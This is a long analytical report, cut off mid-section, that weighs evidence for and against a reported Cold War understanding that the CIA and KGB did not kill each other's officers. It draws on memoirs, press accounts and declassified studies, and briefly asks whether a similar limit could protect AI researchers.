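# Did the CIA and the KGB agree not to kill each other's officers, and could such a limit protect AI researchers?

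## Officers, agents and defectors: whom the reported rule was said to protect

The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the KGB, the Soviet Union's state security service, were the chief rival intelligence services of the Cold War. For decades, each tried to recruit the other side's officials and catch the people who spied for its rival at home. Former officers often say that the two services still did not kill each other's staff, but others who served in the same years say no such rule existed. They disagree partly about what happened and partly about who counted as staff. If two hostile services could keep such a limit without a treaty, rival states might be able to keep one for the people who build advanced AI systems.

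### The Moscow case of 1977

Aleksandr Ogorodnik was a Soviet Foreign Ministry official whom the CIA recruited in South America in 1973. Before he returned to Moscow in October 1974, he asked the CIA for a way to kill himself if the KGB caught him. According to *TRIGON*, a history on the CIA's website titled with his codename, his handlers agreed reluctantly and only after high-level discussion at headquarters. He soon had a post in Moscow that let him photograph classified cables to and from Soviet embassies worldwide. Martha Peterson, a CIA officer at the American embassy there, never met him but handled his dead drops, the hiding places where one person leaves a package for another to collect later.

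Karl Koecher, a CIA translator who also worked for Czechoslovak intelligence, had already passed on what he knew of the case. The KGB arrested Ogorodnik in June 1977, and he took the poison while pretending to write a confession. The CIA dates his death to 22 June; a Russian account, *The Spy Martha Peterson* (2021), dates it to 21 June. A KGB veteran quoted in Espionage History Archive's *CIA vs. KGB Cold War* (2016) also says he killed himself during the arrest. Only KGB men were present, so outsiders can't check the details, but accounts from both services agree that it was suicide.

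The KGB kept the death secret and waited for whoever came to the next drop. On the night of 15 July Peterson left a package in the tower of a railway bridge, and three men grabbed her on the steps as she came down. They drove her to the Lubyanka, the KGB's headquarters and prison, laid out the contents of the package and questioned her for hours. She recalled on CNN's *Declassified* (2016) that they eventually told her she could go "because I was an American working in the embassy". The Soviet Foreign Ministry handed the American ambassador a protest note the next day, and Peterson flew home.

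The KGB caught both people in the operation within a month, and one died while the other left by plane. Her case was not unique. Sellers, a CIA officer, recalls in *The Man Who Arrested Me in Moscow* that the KGB colonel who led his arrest in March 1986 was respectful and professional, "curious and very human". The Soviet state executed the agent Sellers had gone out to meet.

### Three kinds of people

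An intelligence officer is a salaried member of a service. An agent is someone, usually a foreigner, recruited by an officer to supply secrets. Peterson was an officer and Ogorodnik an agent. Macmillan's *Our Spies Are Dying*, an extract from a 2019 book by Eric Haseltine, describes how CIA case officers in Moscow refused to call themselves spies, because they found and ran the people who stole the secrets. A defector is an officer or official who has gone over to the other side.

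Newspapers and politicians mix these words freely, which makes it harder to work out what the rule was. The Washington Post's *Quiet Diplomacy Eased Previous Spy Tensions* (1986) calls Peterson a CIA "agent" and says the Soviets tried her contact and condemned him to death. That is wrong about Ogorodnik, though it fits Anatoly Filatov, whose CIA handler, Vincent Crockett, the Soviets also expelled. A retired official who says that the two sides did not kill each other's "spies" may mean only officers. If he also means agents, he is plainly mistaken. Oleg Kalugin, a retired KGB general, told CNN that the Soviet system sentenced its traitors to death. In 1985 Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, sold the KGB the names of all the Soviet sources he knew of, and arrests and executions followed. A former colleague recalls in The Cipher Brief's *Remembering Aldrich Ames and the Lives He Destroyed* that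 CIA officers spent years wondering whether some error of their own had been the cause.

One person can be both an officer and an agent. Filatov was a colonel in the GRU, Soviet military intelligence, and also an agent for the CIA. His own government sentenced him to death under its own law, which has no bearing on how the KGB treated Americans. The same holds for KGB officers who secretly worked for the CIA. Whether the reported rule covered a victim depends on which service he was loyal to as well as which one employed him.

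Defectors fall outside the reported rule for a similar reason. The Soviet government still considered an officer who had fled to the West a Soviet citizen guilty of treason, and living under American or British protection did not make him an American or British officer. A Soviet attempt to kill him might violate other limits, such as respect for the host country's sovereignty, without breaking this rule.

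### Cover, immunity and expulsion

Peterson was released quickly because she had diplomatic cover. Intelligence services commonly post officers abroad as embassy staff, which puts them under the 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations. Article 29 makes a diplomat's person inviolable and forbids arrest or detention, so, read strictly, it did not permit even Peterson's hours in the Lubyanka. Article 31 gives diplomats immunity from the host country's criminal courts. Under Article 9, the host can declare a diplomat persona non grata at any time, without giving a reason, and the sending state must then recall the person. This expulsion is normally the harshest measure the host can lawfully take against an officer with diplomatic cover.

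The legal scholar Denza, in *Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations*, credits the treaty's success partly to reciprocity, which works as a sanction because a government that jails foreign diplomats invites the same treatment for its own.

Officers without that status had less protection. In May 1978 the FBI arrested two Soviet employees of the United Nations, Rudolf Chernyayev and Valdik Enger, after they had paid a retired American naval officer $16,000 for documents on anti-submarine warfare. According to a later Washington Post account, the CIA argued against a trial because it feared that the KGB would retaliate against CIA people in Moscow. The State Department also objected because it was concerned about arms talks. President Carter went ahead anyway, and a magistrate set bail at $2 million each. Five weeks later the KGB arrested an American businessman in Moscow, Francis Crawford,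 on currency charges. The two governments then released all three men to their ambassadors to await trial. An American court sentenced Chernyayev and Enger to 50 years each, but Washington eventually traded them for five Soviet dissidents and a promise not to execute one of the CIA's Soviet agents.

That promise is revealing. No general understanding covered the agent's life, so the Americans had to buy it separately.

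The Soviets also used publicity. They had said nothing in public about Peterson for nearly a year. Then, in June 1978, the government newspaper *Izvestia* printed her name, her photograph and a lurid story about poison. It indicated that it was publishing the story because of the arrests in the United States, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Russians release spy story after 'bug' row* (1978). A former CIA official told The Washington Post that both services wanted to keep their people out of jail: "You don't have control when your man's in jail." He said the CIA worried about a prisoner's comfort, while the KGB worried that he would defect.

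The Convention binds the country that receives the diplomat, so it set no rule between the CIA and the KGB when their officers faced each other in a third country, in cities such as Vienna or Athens. Local murder law applied, but a service that could hide its part in a death had little to fear from a local court. If the two services had an understanding of their own, third countries are where it would have given officers protection that diplomatic law did not.

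### How much the rule is supposed to forbid

In its narrowest form the rule is that neither service kills the other's serving officers. People who describe it usually claim more than that.

One broad version of the rule forbids any physical attack, including beatings, drugging and kidnapping. Another also rules out trials. The Los Angeles Times' *Honor Among Spies*, a 1996 editorial, described a long-standing unwritten agreement that neither side would kill the other's spies or put them on trial, and that retired officers had the same protection. The Russian Foreign Ministry had just reminded Washington of this agreement. The editorial's account overstates the protection spies had during the Cold War, since Chernyayev and Enger did stand trial. A third version depends on where the killing takes place. NDTV's *जो सोवियत काल में नहीं हुआ, क्या वो कर रहे पुतिन?*, a Hindi report of September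 2026 that relays The Guardian, describes a gentlemen's agreement that neither side would carry out killings on the other's soil. That would protect a Russian dissident in Washington but not a CIA officer in Beirut. A fourth version protects exchanged spies, on the reasoning that nobody will trade prisoners if one side later hunts down the people it gave up.

One version of the rule can be broken while another holds. A kidnapping, or the poisoning of an exchanged spy who had never been an officer of the other side, would break the ban on physical attack but not the narrow rule. This report tests the narrow rule against the record because a death is harder to hide or reinterpret than a scuffle, and because every version except the territorial and exchanged-spy ones includes it. From here on, "the restraint" means only that the CIA and the KGB did not kill each other's serving officers, whatever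 the reason.

The phrase "Moscow rules" has two meanings, which adds to the confusion. It normally refers to advice for officers working under heavy surveillance. The International Spy Museum's *The Moscow Rules* lists ten such maxims, including "Assume nothing" and "Never go against your gut", and quotes Tony Mendez, a former CIA chief of disguise, who recalled that nobody had written them down. The Moscow Times (2013) likewise traces the phrase to the cat-and-mouse games that former CIA officers played in the city. One maxim, "Do not harass the opposition", advises officers not to provoke the people following them. It sounds a little like a truce but involves no promise in return. In *Are Cold War Spy-Craft Norms Fading?* (Masters and Devine), Jack Devine, a CIA veteran, instead applies "Moscow rules" to the supposed agreement between the services. A mention of Moscow rules in a memoir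 is therefore not evidence of an agreement unless the writer clearly means this second sense.

### What would count as evidence of an agreement

Even if there were no recorded case of one service killing the other's officer, that would not show that the two had agreed on anything. They might have had no use for such killings, since a dead officer is soon replaced and an identified one can be watched, approached or expelled. They might have lacked opportunities, or held back because of domestic law or caution. Some killings might have passed for accidents. A clean record is evidence of an agreement only to the extent that it would be surprising without one, and for much of the Cold War it may not have been very surprising.

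The KGB had Peterson alone, at night, in its own prison, but it had nothing to gain from killing her. Keeping her alive gave it photographs, grounds for a diplomatic protest and a story to print when it became useful. Diplomatic law, self-interest and a secret understanding would each have led the KGB to send her home, so her release doesn't show which one protected her.

A tacit agreement is something more specific than good behaviour. It is a limit that each side keeps because it expects the other to keep it, and to retaliate if it is broken, though nobody has signed anything. Four kinds of evidence would point to one:

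1. A service had both a chance and a motive to kill an officer and did not do it. The motive matters as much as the chance, and the best cases would be ones in which the service could have hidden its part.
2. Someone with the authority to order the killing refused, and gave as his reason what the other side would do to his own officers. A refusal on grounds of law or conscience shows restraint of a different kind.
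3. One side passed the other a message about the limit. The two services did have the means: The Moscow Times' *For 20 Years, CIA-KGB Talked Via Back Channels* reports secret meetings for occasions when one feared that the other had strayed "out of bounds".
4. One side protested when it thought the other had broken the limit, and did so in terms of a breach, not merely of a loss.

The second sign alone would show only that one side was afraid, so the third or fourth is needed to show that both sides had the same limit in mind.

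A dispute over a 1996 arrest shows what such evidence looks like when it exists. Vladimir Galkin, who had left the KGB in 1992, flew to New York for a business conference, and the FBI arrested him at the airport for his past work against an American missile-defence programme. The Los Angeles Times' *Fearing Reprisal, U.S. Releases Former KGB Spy* reports that Moscow threatened to arrest Americans in return and that the Russian prime minister telephoned the American vice-president. A spokeswoman for the SVR, the Russian foreign intelligence service, accused the Americans of breaching "the unwritten rules of the game". The CIA sided with the Russians, partly because many of its own retired officers were working in Moscow. The charges were dismissed about two weeks after the arrest. The Justice Department (1996) said that the CIA and the State Department thought dismissal best served the national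 interest, but did not mention the threat.

The record of that case includes a message, a protest and fear of reprisal, and the American government gave way. The case shows that Russian and American officials could treat an unwritten limit as real. But that limit concerned the arrest of retired officers after the Cold War, and nobody's life was at stake, so the case does not show that the two sides had a limit on killing.

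Protests also deserve some skepticism, because a service that has just suffered a loss can always claim that its rival broke a rule. Earlier the same year, the FBI had caught Robert Lipka, a former employee of the US National Security Agency, by having one of its men pose as a Russian spy. The Jamestown Foundation's *Russian Foreign Intelligence Cries Foul in Arrest of Lipka* reports that the SVR complained that this too violated "an unwritten rule of honor" against recruiting people under a false flag. Such a complaint carries more weight if the service had stated the limit beforehand, or had kept to it even when that put it at a disadvantage.

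## The view that the two services had a tacit agreement

The fullest statement of the rule from a former officer came after the poisoning of Sergei Skripal, a colonel in the GRU who had spied for Britain. Russia jailed him for treason, then released him in a spy swap, and he settled in the English city of Salisbury. In March 2018 a nerve agent left him and his daughter critically ill there, and the British and American governments blamed Moscow. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American policy institute, then sent written questions to Jack Devine, whom Spyscape's *Moscow Rules* describes as a former associate deputy director of the CIA.

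Devine replied, in Masters and Devine, that the American and Russian services had held a "gentlemen's agreement" since roughly the Stalin era. "[W]e agreed not to attack each other physically," he wrote, adding that the agreement also ruled out counterfeiting the other side's currency and meddling in its internal politics. He wrote that Russian services had used assassination since tsarist times, and that their targets included Leon Trotsky and the defector Alexander Litvinenko, who died in London in 2006. But to his knowledge they had never used it against CIA personnel, or against Americans in general. He allowed one possible exception, the unexplained illnesses among American and Canadian diplomats in Cuba, but said too little was known about them.

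That contrast between exiles and Americans is the best argument for his view. The KGB hunted down Soviet exiles, so it had the skill to kill abroad and no scruple against it, and something else must have kept CIA officers alive. But the KGB also had a stronger motive to kill exiles than to kill CIA officers. Killing a defector punished him and frightened anyone thinking of following him, which killing a CIA officer would not do.

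Devine mentions the agreement together with the threat of nuclear destruction, but he says that self-imposed ideas of propriety constrained the two countries more. On the American side, he cites the law and the ban on assassination that followed the Church Committee, the Senate's 1970s inquiry into the intelligence agencies. On the Soviet side, he says that the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling body, scrapped many of the KGB's most lethal plans. Either of those restraints would have protected officers even if the two services had no agreement.

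### Other voices after Salisbury

Within days of the attack, Mark Galeotti, a scholar of the Russian security services, wrote about an "old etiquette of espionage". Unlike Devine, he was not a witness, and the etiquette he described covered former spies, not the serving officers whom the narrow rule protects. According to his *Former Russian Spy Scandal Suggests the Old Espionage Rules Are Breaking Down* (2018), former spies were not usually targets. Their new hosts would debrief them, and they would retire into obscurity while their knowledge went out of date. He thought that a man still working for Western intelligence might be at more risk. Intel Today's *The Spying Game* (2020) quotes him as saying, more generally, that the Cold War services shared an understanding of which conduct was acceptable.

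Galeotti believed that the SVR, which grew out of the KGB's foreign espionage branch, and the GRU still largely kept the old culture. He said that the FSB, a domestic security service that had begun to operate abroad, "neither know nor care about the old etiquette", and that competition with it was pushing the other two to take more risks. If he is right, the rule was a habit of particular organisations that had long faced each other, and it could end when a different organisation took over the work, even if nobody in the Kremlin decided to end it.

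Intel Today, an intelligence blog, also asked several former CIA people for their views. John Kiriakou was the firmest, saying "there has indeed always been a 'gentlemen's agreement'" between the two countries not to use violence against each other. Robert Baer said that some services had begun throwing out the rules long ago, which implies that rules had existed, but he did not say what they were. Sabrina de Sousa said only "Rules have exceptions." The blog does not give their dates of service, so a reader can't tell how much each saw of the Cold War KGB.

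Richard Fuisz, who also replied, objected that the question lumped together people with diplomatic passports and people without them, who have no protection if exposed. If safety went with the passport, much of what Kiriakou and other former officers remember as a gentlemen's agreement may have been the ordinary protection that the Vienna Convention gives diplomats.

### Earlier statements

After the 2018 Salisbury poisoning, anyone who wanted to condemn Moscow had a reason to say that the two services had once followed rules, so earlier statements about a tacit agreement deserve more weight. Statements made before 1991 by named officers of either service are hard to find, and the accounts of an agreement printed during the Cold War come from journalists.

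Gunmen shot Richard Welch, the CIA's station chief in Athens, outside his home on 23 December 1975. Two weeks later the American columnist Smith Hempstone wrote that the KGB was probably not responsible, because of an "unwritten understanding" that the two services "do not target each other's senior officers". He had sent an advance copy to General Vernon Walters, the CIA's deputy director, and the agency kept it. Hempstone names no source for the understanding, but his letter to Walters, in which he jokes about the general's "all-seeing eye", suggests that he was on easy terms with people who would know (Hempstone, 1976, *Letter to General Walters from Smith Hempstone*). His column is valuable because he used the rule to reason about a murder before anyone had identified the killers. The idea was evidently in circulation in 1976, so it did not originate in later nostalgia for the Cold War.

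The CIA's leaders were less sure than Hempstone. The Moscow Times reports that William Colby, the agency's director, had CIA officers meet the KGB in Vienna in 1976 to find out whether it was involved in Welch's death. An unnamed source said that the Americans "made it clear we won't stand for it". The senior KGB officer was angry, but the same source said the KGB "remembered the representation".

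A service confident of an agreement arguably would not have needed to ask, but this is also how two sides would maintain an unwritten limit, with one stating what it will not tolerate and the other taking note. The Vienna meeting is closer to an actual message about the limit than anything Devine or Kiriakou describes. However, the account comes from a single anonymous recollection published more than twenty years later. The KGB man may have been angry at the suggestion that his side had broken a rule, or just at being accused of murder.

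Such meetings later became more regular. By 1989 Milton Bearden, chief of the CIA's Soviet division, was managing a formal line of contact called the Gavrilov channel, named after a Russian poet. He recalled in the Los Angeles Times' *An Extraordinary Link for Archenemies in Spying* that it grew up because both sides wanted to talk about "security threats, terrorism, things like that". Neither service let its officers attend alone. The two services could have used the channel to agree on a rule against killing, but its existence doesn't show that they did.

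*PSST* (1988), an October opinion article in the Los Angeles Times, contains the plainest Cold War statement of the narrow rule. Its author wrote that unwritten rules already limited the contest, and that "the murder or kidnaping of rival intelligence officers, for example, is simply unknown". Just before this, he mentions a year-long study in which prominent Americans and Soviets, some of them former intelligence officials, had discussed restraint in espionage. He may have heard the rule from them, although he doesn't say so.

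As evidence he offered the case of Vitaly Yurchenko, a KGB official who defected to the United States, changed his mind, went home and claimed that the CIA had kidnapped him. The Soviet government publicly accepted his story. The author reasoned as follows:

1. Moscow retaliates quickly when it thinks that someone has broken the rules.
2. If the CIA really had kidnapped Yurchenko, Moscow would therefore have kidnapped an American in return.
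3. It didn't, so the Soviets must have known that his defection was genuine.

The argument assumes the rule to explain Yurchenko, so it can't also prove the rule. Its first step is doubtful too. A retired senior CIA official told The Moscow Times that the Soviets had "persuaded themselves we were drugging and kidnapping their officers" and raised the matter through the secret channel. If that is accurate, Moscow could believe in a serious breach and respond by complaining. This weakens the author's inference about Yurchenko but supports the general case for an agreement, since we would expect a side that shared a limit to complain when it thought the other had broken it. The official does not say whether the Soviets accused the CIA of breaking any rule or agreement.

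Other writers of the time wrote about rules more loosely. In 1985, the week after a US Army major was killed in East Germany, Time wrote that superpower espionage had "an etiquette of sorts". The etiquette it described concerned methods of gathering information, and the magazine mentioned it to accuse Moscow of two major breaches.

The phrase "gentlemen's agreement" needs similar care, because on its own it is little evidence of what anyone had agreed. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that in May 1992 the CIA's director, Robert Gates, took a guarded interest in a proposal that the United States and Russia agree on what kinds of spying they would do in each other's countries. The agency remained "distinctly skeptical" of any gentlemen's agreement on the subject. The phrase referred there to something that did not yet exist, while Devine later used it for an arrangement dating from Stalin's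 time. The 1992 proposal was about spying in general, so it doesn't contradict him.

### The Russian side

Nearly all of this testimony is American, although an agreement needs two parties. Russian officials did speak of unwritten rules after Galkin's arrest in 1996, but mostly about arresting former agents rather than killing officers. A former top-ranking KGB officer wrote in a Russian newspaper that the arrest violated an unwritten agreement between the services, and suggested that Russia could retaliate against former CIA officials doing research in Russian archives, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Moscow Again Demands Release of Former Spy*. The Los Angeles Times' *Ex-KGB Agent Detained by U.S. Returns to Moscow* describes the Russian position as a gentlemanly code that let former agents travel freely. The SVR also complained about the Lipka case that year, and the Jamestown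 Foundation quotes its spokeswoman on what was proper between services "maintaining partner-like relations", which the CIA and the KGB had not had.

Only the Los Angeles Times editorial on Galkin attributes a ban on killing to the Russian government, and it paraphrases the government in the newspaper's own slang. Oleg Kalugin, the retired KGB general, denies that any such etiquette existed.

### What the witnesses agree on

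The people who affirm a rule describe it in rather different ways.

| Who states the rule | Whom it protects | What it forbids | Since when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hempstone, columnist, 1976 | Senior officers of both services | Targeting them | Not stated |
| Author in the Los Angeles Times, 1988 | Rival intelligence officers | Murder and kidnapping | Not stated |
| Russian Foreign Ministry, as reported by the Los Angeles Times, 1996 | Each side's spies, including retired ones | Killing and trial | "Long" |
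| Masters and Devine, 2018 | Each side's people | Physical attack, counterfeiting, political meddling | Roughly the Stalin era |
| Galeotti, scholar, 2018 | Mainly former spies | Killing | The Cold War or earlier |
| Kiriakou, in Intel Today, 2020 | The two countries | Violence | Always |

Devine's starting date is the hardest to accept as first-hand knowledge. Stalin died in 1953 and the KGB took that name in 1954, so Devine, who was answering questions in 2018, was almost certainly repeating what older colleagues had told him. The accounts' differences over whom the rule protected are more serious. Hempstone's version would not have protected a junior CIA officer, while Galeotti's is mostly about people who had stopped working.

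Defenders of the rule can fairly reply that people who follow a custom rarely describe its limits the same way, and that most of these accounts agree that the two services did not kill each other's officers. Robert Morton, a thriller writer who belongs to an association of former intelligence officers, argues in OSINT Daily's *Why U.S. and Russian Spies Don’t Kill Each Other* (2026) that there was no treaty, handshake or memo because each side could see that one killing would bring another and that the exchange would be hard to stop. Morton was promoting a novel about a Russian assassin who breaks this rule, and he offers no evidence that any service reasoned this way. Still, he describes how a tacit agreement would work, and such an agreement would leave no signed document.

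A tacit agreement wouldn't produce a treaty, but it should leave other traces. Services record the warnings they send to their stations abroad and their meetings with the enemy. An instruction to a KGB residency (the service's post in a foreign city) not to harm Americans because of what the CIA would do in return would be strong evidence, and so would the KGB's own note of the Vienna meeting. The absence of any such evidence weakens the case that the rule existed.

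The witnesses' agreement is also weaker evidence than their number suggests. Former CIA officers trained together, swapped the same stories and read each other's interviews in retirement, and journalists and scholars got the rule from them. In *Healey on Cold War Conduct* (2015), three years before Salisbury, the cyber-policy scholar Jason Healey stated the rule more flatly than any officer did: "We would never kill a Russian. They will never kill an American spy." He was arguing that cyber espionage had no comparable standards, so he too needed an orderly past for contrast. Most of the other witnesses also had a reason to invoke the rule. Devine wanted American and Russian leaders to hold talks on reinstating it, and it is easier to ask for an old rule back than to propose a new one. The Russians who invoked it in 1996 wanted Galkin released.

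The witnesses may still be right. Former officers are good witnesses to what they expected, and a tacit agreement consists partly of expectations. If CIA officers in Vienna or Athens in the 1970s believed that the KGB would not kill them, and that the CIA would retaliate if it did, then half of such an agreement was in place. But former CIA officers are much weaker witnesses to what the KGB expected of the CIA, or to why the KGB held back. Testimony from a KGB officer who had considered attacking an American and decided against it would be better evidence on those points than the recollections of CIA officers.

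## The view that there was no such rule

Oleg Kalugin, who headed the KGB's foreign counterintelligence from 1973 to the end of 1979, rejects the rule. In that post, he planned the abduction of a CIA officer in Beirut. After the Salisbury poisoning, he told The Guardian that he was "not familiar with any such [spy] etiquette", according to Grunge's *Rules That Spies Followed During The Cold War*.

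Kalugin's denial carries weight because, in his old job, any standing order to leave CIA officers unharmed would have had to reach him. He writes in his memoir, *Spymaster*, that his directorate was growing from 200 officers to 700, and that its first department had the task of penetrating the CIA and the FBI. American veterans could only guess at what the KGB had told its own people.

In the same book, though, he describes limits he took for granted. In 1971 he tried to recruit a CIA officer in New Delhi, and the man refused. The KGB then gave the Indian press its file on the American's sources but held back his name, because it didn't want to provoke the CIA into doing the same. In 1979 an American volunteer whom Kalugin only half trusted sent him a bottle of Scotch. He wondered whether the CIA would poison a KGB general, decided that "even we wouldn't do that", and drank the Scotch. He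 was relying on an expectation about how both services behaved, as a party to a tacit agreement would. But he may just have thought neither side would see any point in poisoning a general.

His comment on Skripal suggests that he considered what Moscow stood to gain, not whether it had broken a rule. Intel Today quotes him as finding the Salisbury attack confusing and unprofessional because he saw no reason to kill a man like Skripal.

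Chris Costa, a colonel who worked in intelligence for 30 years, doesn't recognise a spy rule-book either. He had recently left his job as the White House's senior director for counter-terrorism to run the International Spy Museum in Washington. He pointed to people "being beaten up, roughed up" and said it would be very dangerous to assume that rules existed. The beatings count against Devine's version of the agreement, which forbade any physical attack, but not against a rule that forbids only killing. Costa's warning is good advice whether or not there was a rule, because an officer who wrongly trusts in one could be killed.

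Both men were speaking after an attack on a former officer who had betrayed his own service. The etiquette Galeotti had described in the same debate protected such people. Kalugin had good reason not to recognise it, since he had supervised the abduction of a Soviet defector, who died. His denial is strong evidence against a rule protecting defectors, but weaker evidence against one protecting serving CIA officers, because nobody seems to have asked him about them.

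### The KGB's 13th Department

The KGB had the means to kill. *Soviet Use of Assassination and Kidnapping* (1964) describes them. The CIA wrote this secret study for the Warren Commission, which was investigating the murder of President Kennedy. The study uses "executive action" for state killing and kidnapping abroad, and reports that KGB officers spoke of "liquid affairs".

This work belonged to the 13th Department of the KGB's foreign intelligence directorate. The CIA estimated that the department had 50 to 60 experienced staff in Moscow, under a General Rodin who had earlier been the KGB's chief in Britain. Perhaps 20 to 30 more worked in East Germany, and the department kept support officers at KGB residencies in Western countries. The head of each residency knew whom the department was targeting on his territory. A separate émigré department ran operations against Soviet exiles, including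 murders, and the CIA believed the two departments carried out those murders together.

The 13th Department, which handled assassinations, had the United States and the members of the Western alliances as its main target areas. This appears to be evidence against an agreement to leave Americans alone. But the CIA's analysts also wrote that the department was by then putting most of its effort into sabotage and planning for sabotage, and that assassination attempts abroad had become rarer since Stalin's death.

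Much of this planning was for wartime. Oleg Lyalin, who defected in London in 1971, belonged to Department V, a KGB section that later did similar work. According to a CIA (2026) review of a book about him, he began training in March 1967 as a specialist in sabotage and assassination. Kalugin says that every large KGB station had one Department V officer, and that the one in Washington drew up plans to kill American leaders if war came. A government can observe a limit in peacetime and plan to drop it in war, so these plans don't disprove a peacetime rule. But they make it hard to believe that the KGB objected in principle to killing Americans.

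The study discusses the KGB's known and suspected victims at length, and no serving Western intelligence officer appears among them. The analysts added that there was no proof that any Western leader had been a victim. The absence of officers matters because the Warren Commission wanted to know whether Moscow might have killed an American, and the CIA would have known if its own people had died in suspicious circumstances. However, the analysts believed that the KGB was behind some deaths that passed for accidents, suicides or natural causes, and their account stops in February 1964.

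The victims closest to American intelligence worked for radio stations. In March 1955 an agent poisoned Lisa Stein, an interviewer at an American station in West Berlin, as part of a plan to abduct her. She fell ill too near her home for the plan to work, and neighbours got her to hospital. In November 1959 someone tried to poison the staff of Radio Free Europe, an American-backed broadcaster, through the food in their cafeteria. The CIA took that case from The New York Times and listed it among Soviet operations. If the attribution is right, the Soviets were willing to poison anyone who ate there, including Americans.

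### Émigrés, defectors and dissidents

The best-documented murders are those of two Ukrainian exiles in West Germany. Bogdan Stashinsky, a KGB officer, killed the writer Lev Rebet in 1957 and the nationalist leader Stepan Bandera in 1959. He used a poison meant to make both deaths look natural, and the truth came out only when he surrendered to the West German police in 1961. The following year, a West German court held the Soviet government responsible. According to *A global kill list*, an article in the Russian investigative outlet The Insider, Moscow then decided to authorise killings abroad only in extreme cases.

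The Soviet security service also had people abducted, often through its allies. In July 1952, before the KGB had that name, East German agents seized Walter Linse in West Berlin with Soviet approval. Linse had fled East Germany and become a leader of an anti-communist lawyers' group. The East Germans handed him over to the Soviets, who imprisoned him in the USSR. In 1960 the Soviet Red Cross announced that he had died in a prison camp in December 1953, but fellow prisoners reported seeing him alive in 1954 and 1955.

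Georgi Markov, a Bulgarian writer who worked for the BBC and Radio Free Europe, died in September 1978 after an attacker poisoned him at a London bus stop. The Insider attributes the murder to the Bulgarian secret service, with poison and technical help from the KGB. According to The Insider, Kalugin confirmed that KGB chairman Yuri Andropov personally approved the killing at Bulgaria's request.

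The death of Nikolai Artamonov bears more directly on the rule about officers. Artamonov, a Soviet naval officer, fled to Sweden in 1959 and later worked as an analyst for the US Office of Naval Intelligence under the name Shadrin. The KGB believed it had won him back as a double agent. Kalugin became suspicious when Artamonov twice failed to photograph an internal telephone directory, and invited him to a meeting in Canada as a test. A KGB source inside the Canadian police then confirmed that Artamonov was still working for the Americans.

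In December 1975 the KGB lured him to Vienna with the promise of a meeting with one of its deep-cover officers. On the third evening, KGB men drugged him in a car and drove him to the Czechoslovak border, where Kalugin was waiting. They had given him twice the normal dose of sedative because he was a large man, and he died before reaching Kalugin's car. Kalugin insists that nobody meant to kill him. The plan was to offer him a choice between talking and a firing squad, and then to show him to the press as a loyal Soviet agent. Kalugin thought the operation had been botched, and was surprised when his chief asked which medal he wanted for it.

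Another case in the memoir shows how little the services trusted each other. Sean Burke, an Irishman, had helped George Blake, a British intelligence officer who had spied for Moscow, escape from a London prison to the Soviet Union. When Burke wanted to go home, the KGB's intelligence chief, Alexander Sakharovsky, ordered that he be drugged to damage his brain. Kalugin read in the file that Sakharovsky feared Burke would tell the British where Blake lived, which would expose Blake to assassination. Sakharovsky evidently did not believe that any understanding ruled out a Western service killing a defector in Moscow.

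### Soviet officers who spied for the CIA

The KGB was even harsher with its own. Dmitri Polyakov, a GRU general, spied for the Americans for about twenty years until Americans working for Moscow exposed him and the Soviet state shot him. The CIA also recruited a KGB officer in Jakarta, who had become Communist Party secretary of the KGB's training institute by the time he was caught. He too was tried and executed.

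Kalugin compares that officer with David Barnett, a former CIA man who sold secrets to the KGB and got 18 years in an American prison. He concludes that the CIA dealt harshly with traitors but his own side was "infinitely more severe". Blake told Kalugin several times that Soviet intelligence had assured him none of the agents he had named in the USSR had been shot. Kalugin knew dozens of them were dead but couldn't bring himself to tell Blake.

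### The CIA's plots and the 1976 ban

The CIA also planned killings when it thought they would be useful. In 1975 the Church Committee reported that the agency had plotted to kill Fidel Castro, the Cuban leader, and Patrice Lumumba, the first prime minister of the Congo. The committee found evidence of at least eight plots against Castro between 1960 and 1965, but concluded that no foreign leader had died because of a plot that American officials had started. In February 1976 President Gerald Ford issued an executive order that banned US government employees from engaging in political assassination.

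This history supports the sceptics in one respect. The American government imposed the ban on itself after a scandal at home, and it also decides what the ban covers. Unlike a tacit agreement, the order applied whatever the KGB did. Masters and Devine note that American courts and the executive branch have not treated later attacks on terrorists as assassinations.

But something other than the ban must have kept the CIA from killing KGB officers before 1976. The agency was under no such order for almost three decades, and for some of that time it was trying to kill Castro.

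### The case that killing an officer brought little gain

Sceptics explain this by saying that each service killed when it expected to gain by it. Castro's death, for example, might have changed Cuba's government. But a service gained little by killing a known foreign officer, because the other side would send a replacement, and the service would then have to work out who the new man was, whom he met and what his weaknesses were.

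Once a service had identified a rival officer, he was useful to it alive. In 1977 Kalugin gave Andropov a secret directory of 10,000 current and former CIA people and was ready to publish it around the world to embarrass the agency. Andropov told him to keep it for the KGB's own work, where it would be more valuable. The directory could have served as a list of targets, but the two men discussed it as a source of publicity or intelligence.

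A live officer might also change sides. Kalugin took $25,000 in cash to New Delhi for the CIA man there and offered him $100,000 more if he worked well. In return for $80,000 from the KGB, Barnett named dozens of CIA officers and identified informants the agency had recruited. Most approaches failed, but Kim Philby, the British intelligence officer who had spied for Moscow, told Kalugin that one success in fifty would make the effort worthwhile.

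Petr Deryabin, a Soviet state security officer who defected, had made much the same argument in 1954. According to the CIA, he thought that the assassination of an Allied official was "highly unlikely and probably unprofitable". He also doubted that the Soviets would consider an American official worth kidnapping unless the person was unusually knowledgeable. He was one of the few people from the Soviet side to address the question directly, and he based his answer on what the Soviets would gain, without mentioning an agreement.

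Killing also caused political damage at home and abroad, and on this view politicians set the limits when they judged that damage too great. The Stashinsky trial embarrassed the Soviet leadership, which then approved fewer murders. After Lyalin revealed Department V's plans, Britain expelled 105 Soviets, and the KGB shut the department down. In 1964, the CIA's analysts suspected that bad publicity was already making Moscow more cautious, and they thought the KGB was finding it harder to recruit people willing to commit murder. A Senate inquiry and a president restrained the CIA. None of these limits required the rival service to promise anything, or even to know about them.

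A weakness of this explanation is that almost anything can count as "gain". Deryabin and Yuri Rastvorov, another defector, doubted that the Soviets would murder a defector who had already told Western services what he knew, because the bad publicity would outweigh the benefit. Nikolai Khokhlov, a KGB captain, disagreed. He had defected to the West in 1954 instead of carrying out the murder of the émigré leader Georgiy Okolovich, and had told his story publicly. In 1957 he fell gravely ill in Frankfurt, and the CIA saw a strong possibility that Soviet intelligence had poisoned him.

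Khokhlov's secrets were out by then, so killing him could not have protected them. Moscow may still have gained by frightening other officers. But an explanation based on Moscow's gains would fit any record if those gains are judged only by whether an attack took place. It needs to specify beforehand which officers would have been worth killing.

### Whether the victims fit a narrower rule

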